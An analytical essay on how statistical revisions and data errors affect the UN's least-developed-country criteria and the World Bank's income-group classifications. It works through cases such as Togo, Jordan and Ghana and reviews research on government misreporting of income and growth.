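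The bounds prevent some errors from affecting a country's score. Burundi's estimated stunting rate of 56.5 percent was above the upper bound of 52.5 percent, so it scored zero on that indicator. It would still have scored zero even if the estimate had been up to 4 percentage points too high.

The EVI works in much the same way, with eight equally weighted indicators, except that the committee first takes the logarithm of the number of disaster victims. This reduces the influence of the countries with the most victims, but it makes the score sensitive to proportional errors even when the numbers are small. Between the bounds, doubling the recorded number of victims adds about 12 points to the disaster score and 1.5 points to the EVI, whether the original count was high or low.

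Since 2014 the committee has kept the HAI and EVI thresholds at their 2012 levels. Before that, it reset them at each review according to the scores of a reference group of countries, so revised data for one country could change the threshold for another.

### The gap between joining and leaving

To leave the list, a country must do more than stop meeting the criteria for joining it. The committee designed the rules this way to keep countries from moving on and off the list because of short-term fluctuations.

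| Rule in 2024 | Joining the list | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria to meet | All three | Two, or a very high income alone |
| Income per person | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| HAI | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| EVI | 36 or above | 32 or below |
| Reviews | One | Two in a row |
| When the change takes effect | At once | After a preparatory period |
| Government's consent | Required | Not required |

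If a country graduated on an income of exactly $1,306, that figure would have to be 20 percent too high for the country's true income to be low enough for entry. Revisions as large as those after Jordan's rebasing and Togo's census would fit within that margin, but one as large as Ghana's would not. The 6-point HAI margin allows for an even larger error in a single indicator. Literacy alone would have to be off by 27 percentage points to cover it.

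This margin does not make the graduation line more accurate. In 2024 Benin passed on income by $10 and Nepal missed by $6, both far less than the likely error in either figure. Neither result affected the outcome, because Nepal passed both of the other criteria and Benin failed both. The committee put Ethiopia's income at $1,008, despite the exchange-rate problem that later led the World Bank to leave the country unclassified. That figure did not affect the outcome either, because Ethiopia failed both of the other criteria, with an HAI of 58.1 and an EVI of 36.9.

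The threshold for qualifying for graduation on income alone was twice the normal graduation line in 2020, and the committee raised it to three times the line in 2023. At the 2024 review, Bangladesh, Kiribati, Djibouti and Tuvalu all had incomes above $2,612, which would have been the threshold under the old multiple. Only Tuvalu exceeded the new threshold of $3,918. The change reduced the risk of removing a vulnerable country from the list because of a single statistic.

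Another rule is meant to protect countries that do very badly on one criterion. According to the 2023 review of the criteria, the committee would not recommend such a country for graduation unless it met the other two "by sufficiently high margins". The rule does not specify the size of these margins, and the committee seems to apply it flexibly. In 2024 the committee recommended Djibouti, which had the second-highest vulnerability score of any LDC and an HAI only 0.9 points above the threshold. Djibouti's income was more than twice the income threshold, which may have mattered more.

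The asymmetry makes a faulty figure more likely to keep a country on the list too long than to remove it too early. That seems right, given what a country can lose by graduating. A poor country outside the list has less protection from errors. It must meet all three entry thresholds, so an error that makes any one score look too good can keep it out.

### Two reviews in a row

Because of the second review, a figure that is wrong once, or right only briefly, should not be enough to remove a country from the list. A chart from the UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) lists five countries that met the criteria for the first time in 2021: Cambodia, Comoros, Djibouti, Senegal and Zambia. In 2024, the committee recommended Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal for graduation. It deferred its decisions on Comoros and Myanmar until 2027, according to *ECOSOC Committee for Development Policy Contributes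 to HLPF 2024*, an article from the sustainable development think tank IISD.

Zambia no longer met the graduation criteria in 2024. Its HAI of 71.4 still passed, but its income of $1,113 and its EVI of 39.8 did not. Under a single-review rule, the committee could have recommended Zambia in 2021, and the country might have been preparing to leave the list in 2024 with an income nearly low enough to join it.

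The second review protects better against data errors when it uses new data. Each review averages three years of income and the next comes three years later, so the income data are entirely new and an error in one year's figure is unlikely to affect both reviews. The five-year window for literacy overlaps with the previous one by two years, so the committee could use the same flawed survey twice. Its rule on older values makes this more likely where surveys are rare. For export instability, 17 of the 20 years are the same at both reviews.

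Under the rule, a small error can also delay a country's graduation by years, because a country that fails to meet the criteria at one review has to start again. Timor-Leste had met the criteria at least twice in a row by 2021, when the committee deferred its case, but it fell 0.4 HAI points short in 2024. It now has to pass in 2027 and again in 2030 before the committee can recommend it for graduation. Part of the change in its score may have come from the committee's switch from school enrolment to school completion, which affected two of the six indicators.

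### How governments can challenge the figures

At each review, a subgroup of the committee looks at preliminary figures in January and identifies the countries that appear to qualify. The full committee then meets in late February or early March and decides using final figures.

Before a country's second review, the committee's secretariat shares the preliminary data with the government so the two can resolve any discrepancies. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, prepares a vulnerability profile that compares the committee's indicators with national statistics. The government can present its views at the January meeting and submit written comments before the final decision.

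This lets national statisticians point out that an agency has missed a recent survey or misread a table. A government cannot substitute its own number, because the committee requires internationally available data. A government that wants to keep its trade preferences is also more likely to challenge an income figure that is too high than one that is too low, so the check works best when someone else also looks for errors.

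The committee can also put off a recommendation, which helps guard against figures that reflect only a passing improvement. It has used similar judgement when deciding whether to add countries to the list, refusing to recommend Cameroon in 1997, Ghana in 2000 and Congo in 2000 and 2006 because it thought their problems were temporary.

The committee also relies mainly on judgement to deal with late data. In its 2023 review of the criteria, it acknowledged that delays in official statistics limit how well the scores reflect recent changes. It said it would continue to consider newer estimates before making recommendations, especially after a major shock, as it did for the 2021 review with a special study of the pandemic. These estimates inform the recommendation but do not change the official scores. This avoids mixing firm and provisional data in the index, but it leaves more to the discretion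 of the 24 members.

### What happens when figures change after a decision

The UN Committee for Development Policy, like the World Bank, bases its decisions on the figures available at a fixed date. One of the handbook's principles is that changes to the criteria should not call recent decisions into question. The committee publishes the official data from each review separately from its secretariat's estimates of how scores have changed over time, so readers can see both the figures the committee used and the later estimates.

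Governments have supported this stability. In a draft resolution, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2024) linked stable criteria and procedures to the credibility of the whole category. The drawback is that new data may take up to three years to affect a country's status, compared with one year in the World Bank's system.

The committee reviews new figures every year for countries that are graduating from the least developed country category. In its 2025 monitoring, the UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) compared the scores of six graduating and two recently graduated countries with the thresholds from the 2024 review. LightCastle Partners gives a newer income threshold of $1,346 for the 2026 assessment of Bangladesh, which matches the usual formula applied to the Bank's low-income lines of 2021 to 2023. The $40 difference from the 2024 threshold was irrelevant to Bangladesh,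 but it could matter to a country near the line.

These annual checks matter because the original data is very old by the end of the preparatory period. Cambodia and Senegal are due to graduate in 2029. By then, the average income behind their 2024 recommendations will be about eight years old, measured from the middle of the averaging period. The delay also gives the UN time to notice a reversal. In 2021 Angola was due to leave the list in 2024, but at that year's review it met only the income criterion, and it remained an LDC.

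### Rules for the 2027 review

The committee will next review the list in 2027, when it is due to evaluate Comoros, Myanmar, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda (UN Committee for Development Policy, 2025). Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda met the criteria for the first time in 2024, on human assets and vulnerability. Their incomes were well below the graduation threshold, so they qualify only if they meet both of the other criteria, and a slightly lower human assets score would disqualify Uganda or Rwanda.

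The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025) sets out new procedures for this and later reviews. A year after a country first meets the criteria, the committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur for that country. The rapporteur meets the government and the UN's senior official in the country, and helps identify what further information the committee needs. This should reveal data problems well before the January meeting.

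The committee also invites the government to submit a written statement, including on risks to the progress the country has made. If the country then meets the criteria a second time, the committee will recommend graduation unless it finds a significant risk that the country will stop meeting them in the near to medium term. It will normally consider putting off the decision only if the government has asked in writing.

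The committee previously had more discretion over whether to recommend a country. The new presumption makes the outcome more predictable, but it relies more on governments to spot bad data, and a government that wants to graduate may not object to an overstated literacy rate. If Uganda again scores 0.3 points above the HAI threshold, the committee could reasonably regard that as a significant risk, but under the new procedure it would not normally defer the case unless Uganda asked.

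The committee will also normally state that a country needs five years to prepare, although the standard period remains three. It can recommend a further extension if the government requests one in writing and an external shock disrupts the preparations or threatens the country's eligibility. The Financial Express' *UN committee positive on Bangladesh’s request to defer LDC graduation* describes Bangladesh's 2026 request. The country had a very low risk of falling below the thresholds, so its case depended on disruption to its preparations.

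None of the 2025 changes alters the data windows or the rules for filling gaps. IISD's *Ahead of Major Summits, UN Calls for Recommitment to SDGs* reports that the committee reviewed the criteria themselves in February 2026 to prepare for the 2027 review, but it lists no changes to them. If the income formula stays the same, the committee will average the Bank's low-income lines for 2023 to 2025, which are $1,145, $1,135 and $1,175. The threshold would then be about $1,152 for joining and about $1,382 for leaving.

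Two of the committee's 2025 proposals would deal with countries whose scores fall after a decision, but both need a new General Assembly resolution. One would let a country that no longer meets the criteria stop its graduation, if the committee finds the setback is more than temporary and the Council and the Assembly agree. The other would let a country rejoin the list if it stops meeting the graduation criteria within nine years of leaving. Under the existing rules, a former LDC has to meet all three entry thresholds to return. For example, a country that graduated on an income of $1,400 and an HAI of 67, but later learned the correct figures were $1,250 and 64, would be too well off to rejoin under these rules.

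## The record of reclassifications caused by new data

Ten economies changed income group in the World Bank's July 2025 and July 2026 updates, four of them after a large statistical revision. Cabo Verde, Namibia and Togo had new population estimates, and Jordan rebuilt its national accounts. Recalculating their incomes without the revisions suggests that Cabo Verde and Namibia would have stayed in their old groups, while Togo and Jordan would still have moved, but narrowly.

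### The 2025 and 2026 moves without the revisions

The Bank attributes the other six moves mainly to growth. Costa Rica's economy, for example, had grown an average of 4.7 percent a year for three years, and Sri Lanka was recovering from its 2022 crisis.

The effect of a revision on income per person is easy to remove. The World Bank reports that the UN cut its estimate of Cabo Verde's population by 12.8 percent, so multiplying the published income per person by 0.872 gives the figure under the old estimate. For Namibia, where the UN raised its population estimate by 13.8 percent, the multiplier is 1.138. Jordan's revision added 3.6 billion dinars to its 2023 GDP, bringing it to 39.8 billion, according to *Gov’t Overhauls National Accounts, Adding 3.6 Billion Dinars to GDP* (2025), a report by Petra, Jordan's state news agency. That is an increase of 9.9 percent, so Jordan's published income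 per person has to be divided by 1.099.

| Country and date of move | Revision | Published income | Income without the revision | Threshold | Group without the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde, July 2025 | Population down 12.8% | $5,000 | $4,360 | $4,495 | Lower-middle, as before |
| Namibia, July 2025 | Population up 13.8% | $4,240 | $4,825 | $4,495 | Upper-middle, as before |
| Togo, July 2026 | Population down 11.7% | $1,350 | $1,192 | $1,175 | Lower-middle, still a move up |
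| Jordan, July 2026 | GDP up 9.9% | $5,260 | About $4,780 | $4,635 | Upper-middle, still a move up |

The calculation assumes that each revision changed the latest year's figure by the same percentage as the figure for the year for which it was reported, and that the exchange-rate conversion did not change. These assumptions are fairly safe for a population revision, which changes only the population that income is divided by. They are weaker for Jordan, because a rebasing can also change measured growth and the domestic price index that the Atlas method uses.

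The population revision accounts for almost all of the published 12.9 percent drop in Namibia's income per person. With the old population figures, income per person would have fallen by less than 1 percent, from $4,870 to $4,825. The Bank's list of causes is misleading because it begins with slower growth and a slump in mining, where output fell by 1.2 percent after growing by 19.3 percent, as demand for diamonds weakened.

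The population revisions for Cabo Verde and Namibia were both larger than needed to change their income groups. A cut of just over 3 percent would have moved Cabo Verde up, and an increase of a little over 7 percent would have moved Namibia down.

### Togo's two revisions

The World Bank calls the population revision "the deciding factor" in Togo's move. The table seems to contradict this, since Togo would have crossed the threshold by $17 even with its old population figure. But the Bank's data also contain a second revision, which its explanation does not mention.

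In July 2025, the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Togo* (2025) gave $1,043 for 2024, and its *Population, Total for Togo* (2025) gave 9,515,236 people. Multiplying the two gives a GDP of $9.93 billion. A year later, the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Togo* (2026) gave $10.64 billion for 2024, 7.2 percent more, while its *Population, Total for Togo* (2026) gave a lower 2024 population of 8,406,558.

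If the GDP revision raised 2025 income by the same 7.2 percent, there are four possible figures for Togo in July 2026, when the threshold was $1,175:

| | Old population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Old GDP | $1,112 | $1,259 |
| New GDP | $1,192 | $1,350 |

Togo would have remained a low-income country only if neither revision had happened. Either one was enough to move it. The population revision was still the larger of the two. Togo's published income rose by 34 percent in a year, from $1,010 to $1,350. The new population accounts for a rise of about 13 percent, the new GDP for 7 percent, and growth, prices and exchange rates for the remaining 10 percent. (The three multiply together, so they add up to less than 34.)

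A rough check gives a similar answer. Income per person, calculated from the World Bank's *Gross National Income for Togo* (2026) and the new population series, rose 9.3 percent between 2024 and 2025 at market exchange rates. Raising the $1,010 published in July 2025 by that percentage gives $1,104, which is also below the threshold.

The GDP revision came first. By mid-December 2025, the World Bank showed GDP per person of $1,119 for 2024, which is the higher GDP divided by the old population. The Bank added the lower population to its data some time in the following six months. The Togolese press was already using the lower population by May, when *Togo Nears Lower-Middle-Income Status as GDP Per Capita Reaches $1,400* (Kakpo, 2026) divided GDP by a UN estimate of 8.5 million people. The article attributed Togo's progress to economic growth and did not mention the census.

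Kakpo also thought Togo's access to cheap loans from the International Development Association might shrink, but only gradually. Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal had all moved up earlier and still borrowed heavily from the association. Senegal's portfolio alone was nearly $2.8 billion.

### Jordan's five moves

Jordan has changed income group at least five times since 2011, and revisions played a part in three of those moves.

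| Date | Move | Revision the Bank mentions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Up to upper-middle | None |
| July 2017 | Down to lower-middle | Population raised |
| July 2018 | Up to upper-middle | None |
| July 2023 | Down to lower-middle | Population raised 8.6 percent |
| July 2026 | Up to upper-middle | GDP raised almost 10 percent |

In 2017, Jordan's income per person fell from $4,680 to $3,920, just below the $3,956 threshold for the upper-middle group. The World Bank's *Jordan Country Reclassification* (2017) attributes the fall to the new population figures, slower growth and low inflation. It does not give the size of the population revision, but if it was much over 1 percent, Jordan would have stayed in the upper-middle group without it. The threshold then fell to $3,895, according to the World Bank's *New country classifications by income level* (2018), so Jordan could have moved back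 up the following July with no rise in income.

Jordan's population is hard to estimate partly because many refugees live there. The World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook* (2026) cites a census count of about 1.3 million Syrians in 2015. The World Bank (2023) attributed Jordan's second move down mainly to another upward revision of its population estimate, based on census data.

The 2023 revision raised Jordan's population by 8.6 percent and the 2026 revision raised its GDP by 9.9 percent, so together they leave income per person only about 1 percent higher. Jordan nevertheless spent three years in the lower group, because the Bank received the new population figures before the new national accounts. Petra describes a four-year overhaul of the accounts, with help from the IMF and a UN regional commission. A country can therefore be in the wrong group because one of its inputs is more up to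 date than the other.

It is less clear whether Jordan needed the rebasing to move up in 2026. The Bank says the revision was the reason, but dividing out the increase it made to 2023 GDP leaves an income of about $4,780, still above the threshold. Starting instead from the $4,430 published in 2025 and adding 2.8 percent growth and 1.8 percent inflation gives only about $4,636, at the very bottom of the upper-middle group. Population growth would lower that figure, and the exchange-rate conversion could move it either way. The rebasing may also have raised 2025 income by more than it raised 2023 GDP. If it raised 2025 income by 13.5 percent or more, Jordan needed it to move up.

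### How long countries stayed in the wrong group

Applying each revision to the previous year's income shows that all four countries were probably in the wrong group a year before they moved.

| Country and year | Income published then | Income with the later revision | Threshold then | Group on revised income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde, July 2024 | $4,280 | $4,908 | $4,515 | Upper-middle |
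| Namibia, July 2024 | $4,870 | $4,279 | $4,515 | Lower-middle |
| Togo, July 2025 | $1,010 | $1,144 | $1,135 | Lower-middle |
| Jordan, July 2025 | $4,430 | $4,870 | $4,495 | Upper-middle |

Togo's result is the closest, at $9 above the threshold. If its GDP revision is included too, the figure rises to about $1,226.

The Bank's annual freeze caused only part of this delay, because a country could not have moved before the revised data existed. Jordan announced its new accounts on 30 November 2025 and moved up seven months later. Togo waited at most six and a half months, since the Bank was still using the old population figure in mid-December. The higher GDP alone would have raised Togo's 2024 income to only about $1,083, not enough to move it up before the population figure changed. For Cabo Verde and Namibia, the freeze can have delayed reclassification by at most twelve months, the time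 between the two July lists.

The cost to these countries was therefore somewhere between a few months and a year each.

### Near misses

Viet Nam missed the upper-middle-income group by $5 in July 2025. The gap before rounding was at most $10, so a population estimate about 0.2 percent lower would have closed it. Togo's population revision was more than fifty times that size.

Viet Nam's near miss delayed its move up by only one year. After 8 percent growth in 2025, it was $335 above the new threshold. The Philippines, which had been $25 short in July 2025, also moved up a year later.

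Given the rounding, $5 is the smallest possible distance from a threshold, and at least three other countries have been that close:

- Argentina lost its high-income status in July 2019 on an income of $12,370, when the upper-middle group ended at $12,375. The World Bank's *New country classifications by income level* (2019) shows its income a year earlier as $13,040.
- Tajikistan remained a low-income country in July 2020 on $1,030, with the threshold at $1,035. It moved up the next year on $1,060.
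- Indonesia moved up in July 2020 on $4,050, with the threshold at $4,045. The World Bank (2021) moved it back down a year later, when the pandemic had reduced its income to $3,870.

No statistical office measures income per person to within $5. In these cases, the data could not reliably show which side of the threshold the country was on, but the Bank still had to choose a group.

### Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya

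Three African rebasings were much larger than Jordan's. Two of the countries changed income group at the next update, and the third did not.

Ghana published new national accounts in November 2010. They raised its 2006 GDP by 60 percent, according to the World Bank's *World Development Indicators* (2011). The following July, the World Bank's *Changes in Country Classifications* (2011) listed Ghana as moving from low to lower-middle income. Moss and Majerowicz, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, give Ghana's GDP per person in 2010 as $1,363. Without a 60 percent increase, it would have been about $850, well below the $1,005 threshold. The Bank uses a slightly different measure from GDP per person, but the gap is wide enough that Ghana almost certainly would not have moved up without the revision.

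The revision also made Ghana's government look worse at collecting taxes, although it had not collected any less money. In Modern Ghana's *Ghana now a lower middle income country* (2011), the finance minister says that the revision reduced tax revenue from 22 percent of GDP to 13.1 percent.

Kenya's rebasing in September 2014 raised the measured size of its economy by 25 percent, and the country moved up to lower-middle income in July 2015. Business Daily's *World Bank confirms Kenya’s lower-middle income status* links the move to the rebasing. Like Ghana, Kenya waited most of a year for the next update of the income groups. Bangladesh, Myanmar and Tajikistan made the same move in the World Bank's *New Country Classifications* (2015), so Kenya's change would not have stood out to someone reading only the list.

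Nigeria had the largest revision of the three. In April 2014, its statistics bureau raised its estimate of 2013 GDP by about 89 percent, but Nigeria's income group did not change. It was already lower-middle income in 2011, according to Ghana Business News' *World Bank formally classifies Ghana’s economy as middle-income*, and neither the World Bank's *Updated Income Classifications* (2014) nor the 2015 list includes it among the countries that changed groups.

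The width of the groups explains the difference. In July 2014, the lower-middle group ran from $1,046 to $4,125, so a country at the bottom could almost quadruple its income without leaving the group. A country's distance from the next threshold can matter more than the size of the revision. Nigeria stayed in the same group after a revision nearly doubled the measured size of its economy, but an error of a fraction of a percent could have moved Viet Nam to a different group.

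### How often the Bank cites a revision

Since July 2020, the World Bank has usually explained why countries changed income group. It named revised data or a new exchange-rate treatment as a significant cause of 14 of the 52 changes (27 percent) between then and July 2026.

| What changed | Countries that moved up | Countries that moved down |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts | Benin, Nauru and Tanzania (2020), Haiti (2021), Algeria (2024), Jordan (2026) | None |
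| Population | Moldova (2021), American Samoa (2023), Cabo Verde (2025), Togo (2026) | Jordan (2023), Namibia (2025) |
| Exchange rates | None | Sudan (2020), Iran (2021) |

All six national accounts revisions moved countries up. Such revisions often add activity that the old accounts missed. Algeria's statisticians, for example, began counting research and development as investment and improved their coverage of the informal economy. The World Bank (2024) reports that this raised GDP by an average of 13.3 percent over 2018 to 2022. Population revisions went in both directions. The largest was in American Samoa, where the 2020 census led the UN to cut its population estimate by 18.3 percent.

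The two exchange-rate cases involved the biggest errors, and both led to larger changes than any revision that followed a census in the countries in the table. The World Bank (2020) cut Sudan's income for 2018 from $1,560 to $840. The upper limit of the low-income group was $1,025 when the Bank first used the $1,560 figure, so Sudan had been in the wrong group for at least a year. Iran's income fell from $5,240 to $2,870 between the 2020 and 2021 lists, after the Bank changed how it accounted for the country's multiple exchange rates.

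The count of 14 is approximate. A revision that the Bank mentions may not have caused the reclassification, and the Bank does not mention every revision, as the case of Togo's GDP shows. It gave few reasons in its earlier lists. In July 2019, its figure for Zimbabwe's income rose from $910 to $1,790, Comoros's from $760 to $1,320 and Senegal's from $950 to $1,410. The Bank did not explain these changes, but ordinary growth cannot produce such large increases in a year, so revisions probably caused them.

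The Bank's own tables can also obscure a revision. The 2021 list gives Moldova's income as $4,560 for 2019 and $4,570 for 2020, a rise of only $10. But the Bank had classified Moldova as lower-middle income in July 2020, when the threshold was $4,045, well below $4,560. The table presumably shows the 2019 figure after the population revision, not the figure the Bank used for that classification.

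### Moves that did not last

The Bank's lists from July 2014 to July 2024 contain 89 moves between groups. The Bank reversed 21 of them, nearly a quarter, within two years. Most of the 21 lasted only one year. The Bank reversed another seven after exactly three years.

One of the 21 is Argentina's move to high income in 2015. The World Bank (2016) then left the country unclassified while it waited for revised national accounts, and by July 2017 Argentina was upper-middle income again. Croatia and Jordan moved down in the World Bank's *New country classifications by income level* (2017) and back up in 2018.

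Many of the reversals reflect real events. Belize, Panama and Romania dropped a group in 2021 because of the pandemic, and the World Bank (2022) moved all three back up after their economies recovered. West Bank and Gaza moved up in 2023 and back down in 2024, after the war that began in October 2023 reduced its output. More accurate data would not have prevented these changes.

Moves that the Bank linked to new data or a new exchange-rate treatment lasted longer than other moves. Of the moves made between July 2020 and July 2024, the Bank reversed none of these ten within two years, compared with 10 of the other 32. The numbers are small, and the pandemic caused several of the reversals, but the difference makes sense. A large revision often puts a country well past a threshold and permanently changes the level of its income, while a year of modest growth may leave it only just above the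 threshold, where the next shock can push it back.

Exceptions include Jordan's 2017 move, which lasted only a year despite the population revision, and Iran's 2021 and Jordan's 2023 moves, which the Bank reversed after three years. Even so, the pattern complicates the case for a buffer. Making every country wait three years would have prevented many short-lived moves, but it would also have kept Benin, Haiti and Algeria in groups that their revised accounts already showed to be wrong.

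## Statistical studies of revisions and of misreporting

The record of reclassifications covers only countries whose revisions moved them across a threshold. Economists compare successive editions of the same database to find out how large revisions usually are, and they look for deliberate misreporting in patterns that honest errors would be unlikely to produce. They have found that revisions are larger for poor countries than for others. They have also found thin evidence that governments understate income to keep cheap loans, and considerably stronger evidence that autocracies overstate growth.

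### How large revisions are and which way they run

Many countries produce too little data for a firm early estimate of their income. Akbal and Giannone (2026) report in *Nowcasting Low-Income Countries Through Global Linkages*, an IMF working paper, that only 42 percent of economies have more than 20 years of quarterly GDP estimates. They fill the gaps with a model that uses more frequent data from the rest of the world to turn annual figures into quarterly ones. Such a model can detect a global slump quickly, but it has little information about local shocks, such as a failed harvest.

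Estimates can change a lot in six months. The statistics blog freerangestats.info, in *World Economic Outlook* (2025), divided the IMF's April 2025 estimates by those of October 2024. The Marshall Islands stood out, mainly because a census had sharply lowered its population estimate.

*Output Data Revisions in Low-Income Countries*, by Ley and Misch, used the same IMF database to study forecasts, estimates for the current year and early figures for past years. On average, revisions were larger in low-income countries than in others, and the early figures were much more optimistic. This can be true even though every revision of national accounts in the World Bank's explanations since 2020 moved a country up. Forecasters may be too hopeful about the latest year's growth while the national accounts leave out part of the economy.

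Ley and Misch also found that economic and technical factors drive the revisions, rather than the IMF's internal politics, which people commonly assume to be the cause. This finding does not rule out political pressure on the national offices that supply the data.

When a country has no figure at all, the method used to fill the gap can introduce its own errors. *GDP Growth Rates* quotes a World Bank manual that assumes a country without data grew at the average rate of others in its region or income group. If those countries grew by 5 percent a year while its own income stagnated, its estimated income would be almost 16 percent too high after three years. Using income groups also makes the method partly circular, because a country's current group affects the estimate that could later be used to classify it.

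The size of a revision shows how much error statisticians have found, which may be less than the total. The economic historian Morten Jerven has described how little data, money and technical capacity many African statistical offices have. A country that cannot afford to rebuild its accounts may go for decades without a large revision and look more reliable than one that can. In *GDP numbers in poor countries are usually fake*, the commentator Oks counts Ghana and Nigeria among the better cases, despite their enormous revisions, because they keep their statistics reasonably current.

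### Two versions of the same database

*Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) gives the clearest measurement of how much growth estimates can change. It compares versions 6.1 and 6.2 of the Penn World Table, a database that converts GDP into common international prices. The versions came out four years apart and used the same international price survey and nearly identical national accounts. Equatorial Guinea had the slowest growth of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999 in version 6.1, but the second fastest in version 6.2.

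Across all countries, the average difference in growth between the versions was close to zero, so neither gave systematically higher growth. But the differences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.08 percentage points a year for growth over 29 years, when average growth was only about 1.5 percent, and 5.39 points for growth in single years. In the published version of the study, Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2013) report that the differences were also larger for small countries and for years far from the price survey.

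If the differences in separate years were unrelated, averaging over 29 years would divide them by the square root of 29, reducing 5.39 points to about 1.0. The actual figure is 1.08, so the yearly differences behave much like random noise. This is less reassuring for sorting countries by income than for studying long-run growth, because the level of income in any year reflects all the growth since the base year, including the accumulated errors. A difference of 1.08 points a year for 29 years changes the final level by about 37 percent.

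These figures probably overstate the instability of the World Bank's income groups, because much of the variation came from the Penn World Table's own methods, which the Atlas method does not use. The figures do support the decision of the Bank and the UN committee to avoid purchasing power parities. Johnson and colleagues also warned against assuming that the latest version of the table is the best, since some changes in method had bureaucratic or political causes.

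### Two opposed reasons to misreport

A government near an aid threshold has a reason to look poor. In *Income Thresholds and Aid Responses*, Knack, Xu and Zou (2013) estimated that total aid fell by roughly 20 percent after a country crossed the income line for cheap loans from the International Development Association (IDA). They followed countries from 1987 to 2010 and allowed for differences in income, population, political freedom and quality of policy.

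IDA provides only about a tenth of all aid, so most of the loss came from cuts by other donors that treated IDA's lending line as a signal. Japan and Italy cut their aid sharply, the United States showed no clear response and Germany gave more. Crossing the World Bank's low-income threshold had no detectable effect once Knack and colleagues accounted for the lending line. The incentive to misreport for the sake of aid therefore lies mainly at the lending line, not at the boundary between income groups.

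AidData, in *As budgets shrink, study finds little evidence aid is directed to the worst-off*, cites another study that found larger losses, of 92 percent of IDA aid and 59 percent of all aid. Those figures measure aid as a share of national income, which falls when a country's income rises, even if the amount of aid does not fall. Countries have a similar incentive at the high-income threshold, because those that stay above it eventually lose official aid. The Center for Global Development, in *Any Change to ODA Eligibility Should Lower the Graduation Criteria*, notes that donors can postpone this loss only by unanimous agreement.

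Governments can also have the opposite incentive, to look successful. Voters may reject a government when the economy is weak, and a dictator may lose the army's support. The two incentives affect different figures and leave different signs in the data.

| | Looking poor | Looking successful |
|---|---|---|
| Figure to distort | Income per person near an aid threshold | Yearly economic growth |
| Pattern that would suggest manipulation | Too many countries just below the line and too few just above | More reported growth in autocracies for the same growth in night-time light |
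| Innocent pattern that looks similar | Slow-growing countries that stay near the line for years | Growth in autocracies that really does produce less light |

### Do countries bunch below the loan threshold?

The first test assumes that, without misreporting, the number of cases changes smoothly with income across an administrative line. Suppose that over many years, accurate figures would put countries within $50 below the line 40 times and within $50 above it 40 times. If governments in eight of the upper cases lowered their reported incomes to just below the line, there would be 48 cases below and 32 above. Economists fit a smooth curve to the number of cases on each side and check whether the two curves meet at the line.

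Knack and colleagues applied this test to 1,895 yearly income figures from 95 countries and found no significant jump (p = 0.144, so if there were no real jump, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven). In their draft, they describe the estimated jump from left to right as negative, which would mean slightly more cases below the line, but they then call this the opposite of what bunching would produce, so the direction is unclear. *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations*, the World Bank's working-paper version, also reports no evidence of bunching.

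The test could easily miss some manipulation. It included small islands that are exempt from the income line and so had no reason to understate their income to stay below it. Governments also supply their figures before the Bank publishes the new threshold, so a cautious government would aim well below the old one, and the manipulated figures would be spread out instead of bunched just under the line. The income data came from World Development Indicators, which the Bank keeps revising, so later corrections may have removed the evidence.

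Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) dealt with this last problem in *Does it pay to be poor?* by comparing the current online data with income figures from old printed issues of the *World Bank Atlas*, which had undergone much less revision. In the printed figures, countries that depended heavily on aid showed a pattern around the IDA line consistent with under-reporting, but other countries did not. The pattern was absent from the revised online data, even among aid-dependent countries.

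The contrast between the two groups of countries is the best evidence for manipulation, because a general flaw in the *Atlas* figures should have affected both. But the result was somewhat sensitive to removing single countries, so a few cases may account for much of it. Unmanipulated figures could also cluster near the line. Knack and colleagues found that many countries crossed it two, three or four times, and about a third of the crossings were downward. A few aid-dependent countries that stayed just below the line for a decade could produce such a cluster.

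If the early figures were false, later revisions corrected the Bank's database but not the decisions already based on those figures. A government could therefore benefit from an understated figure, but to keep benefiting it would have to understate the new figure each year.

### Comparing growth with night-time lights

Researchers can check a government's GDP figures against satellite records of light over its territory, which the government cannot alter. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) developed a way to use this light to improve growth estimates for countries with poor national accounts. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018) adapted the method to look for manipulated GDP figures in 179 countries between 1992 and 2008.

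Martinez's test concerns the relationship between the two measures. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × A × ln(light) + other terms

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and A is a score from the campaign group Freedom House, from 0 (freest) to 6 (most authoritarian). The other terms account for lasting differences between countries, events that affect every country in a given year, and the direct effect of autocracy on GDP. If nobody manipulates the figures, b should be zero, because a given increase in light should go with the same reported growth everywhere.

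Martinez estimated a at 0.238 and b at 0.012. When light increases by 10 percent, GDP rises by about 2.3 percent in the freest countries and about 3.0 percent in the most authoritarian. This implies that the most authoritarian governments report 1.15 to 1.3 times their true growth, depending on the measure of autocracy. The published version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022), put the overstatement at about 35 percent. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and true growth of 2 percent would appear as 2.7 percent.

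The main explanation other than misreporting is that autocracies grow differently from other countries. If an autocracy grows by expanding a capital that is already bright, its GDP can rise with little change in recorded light, because the satellite has a maximum reading. Growth in farming or government services may also produce less light than growth in housing and shops. A constant difference of this kind would not affect b, but one that widened as the economy grew would.

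Martinez tested many such explanations, including farming's share of the economy, urbanisation, access to electricity, the weakness of statistical offices and the number of areas at the maximum reading. None removed the gap between autocracies and democracies. The gap also widened when governments had more to gain from exaggerating, in years of weak growth and, in the least free countries, in the year before an election.

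The breakdown of GDP supports the same conclusion. Martinez found the gap in investment and government spending, for which the government supplies much of the data. There was no gap in exports or imports, which trading partners also record, or in household consumption, which can be checked against surveys. An innocent explanation would also have to account for this difference.

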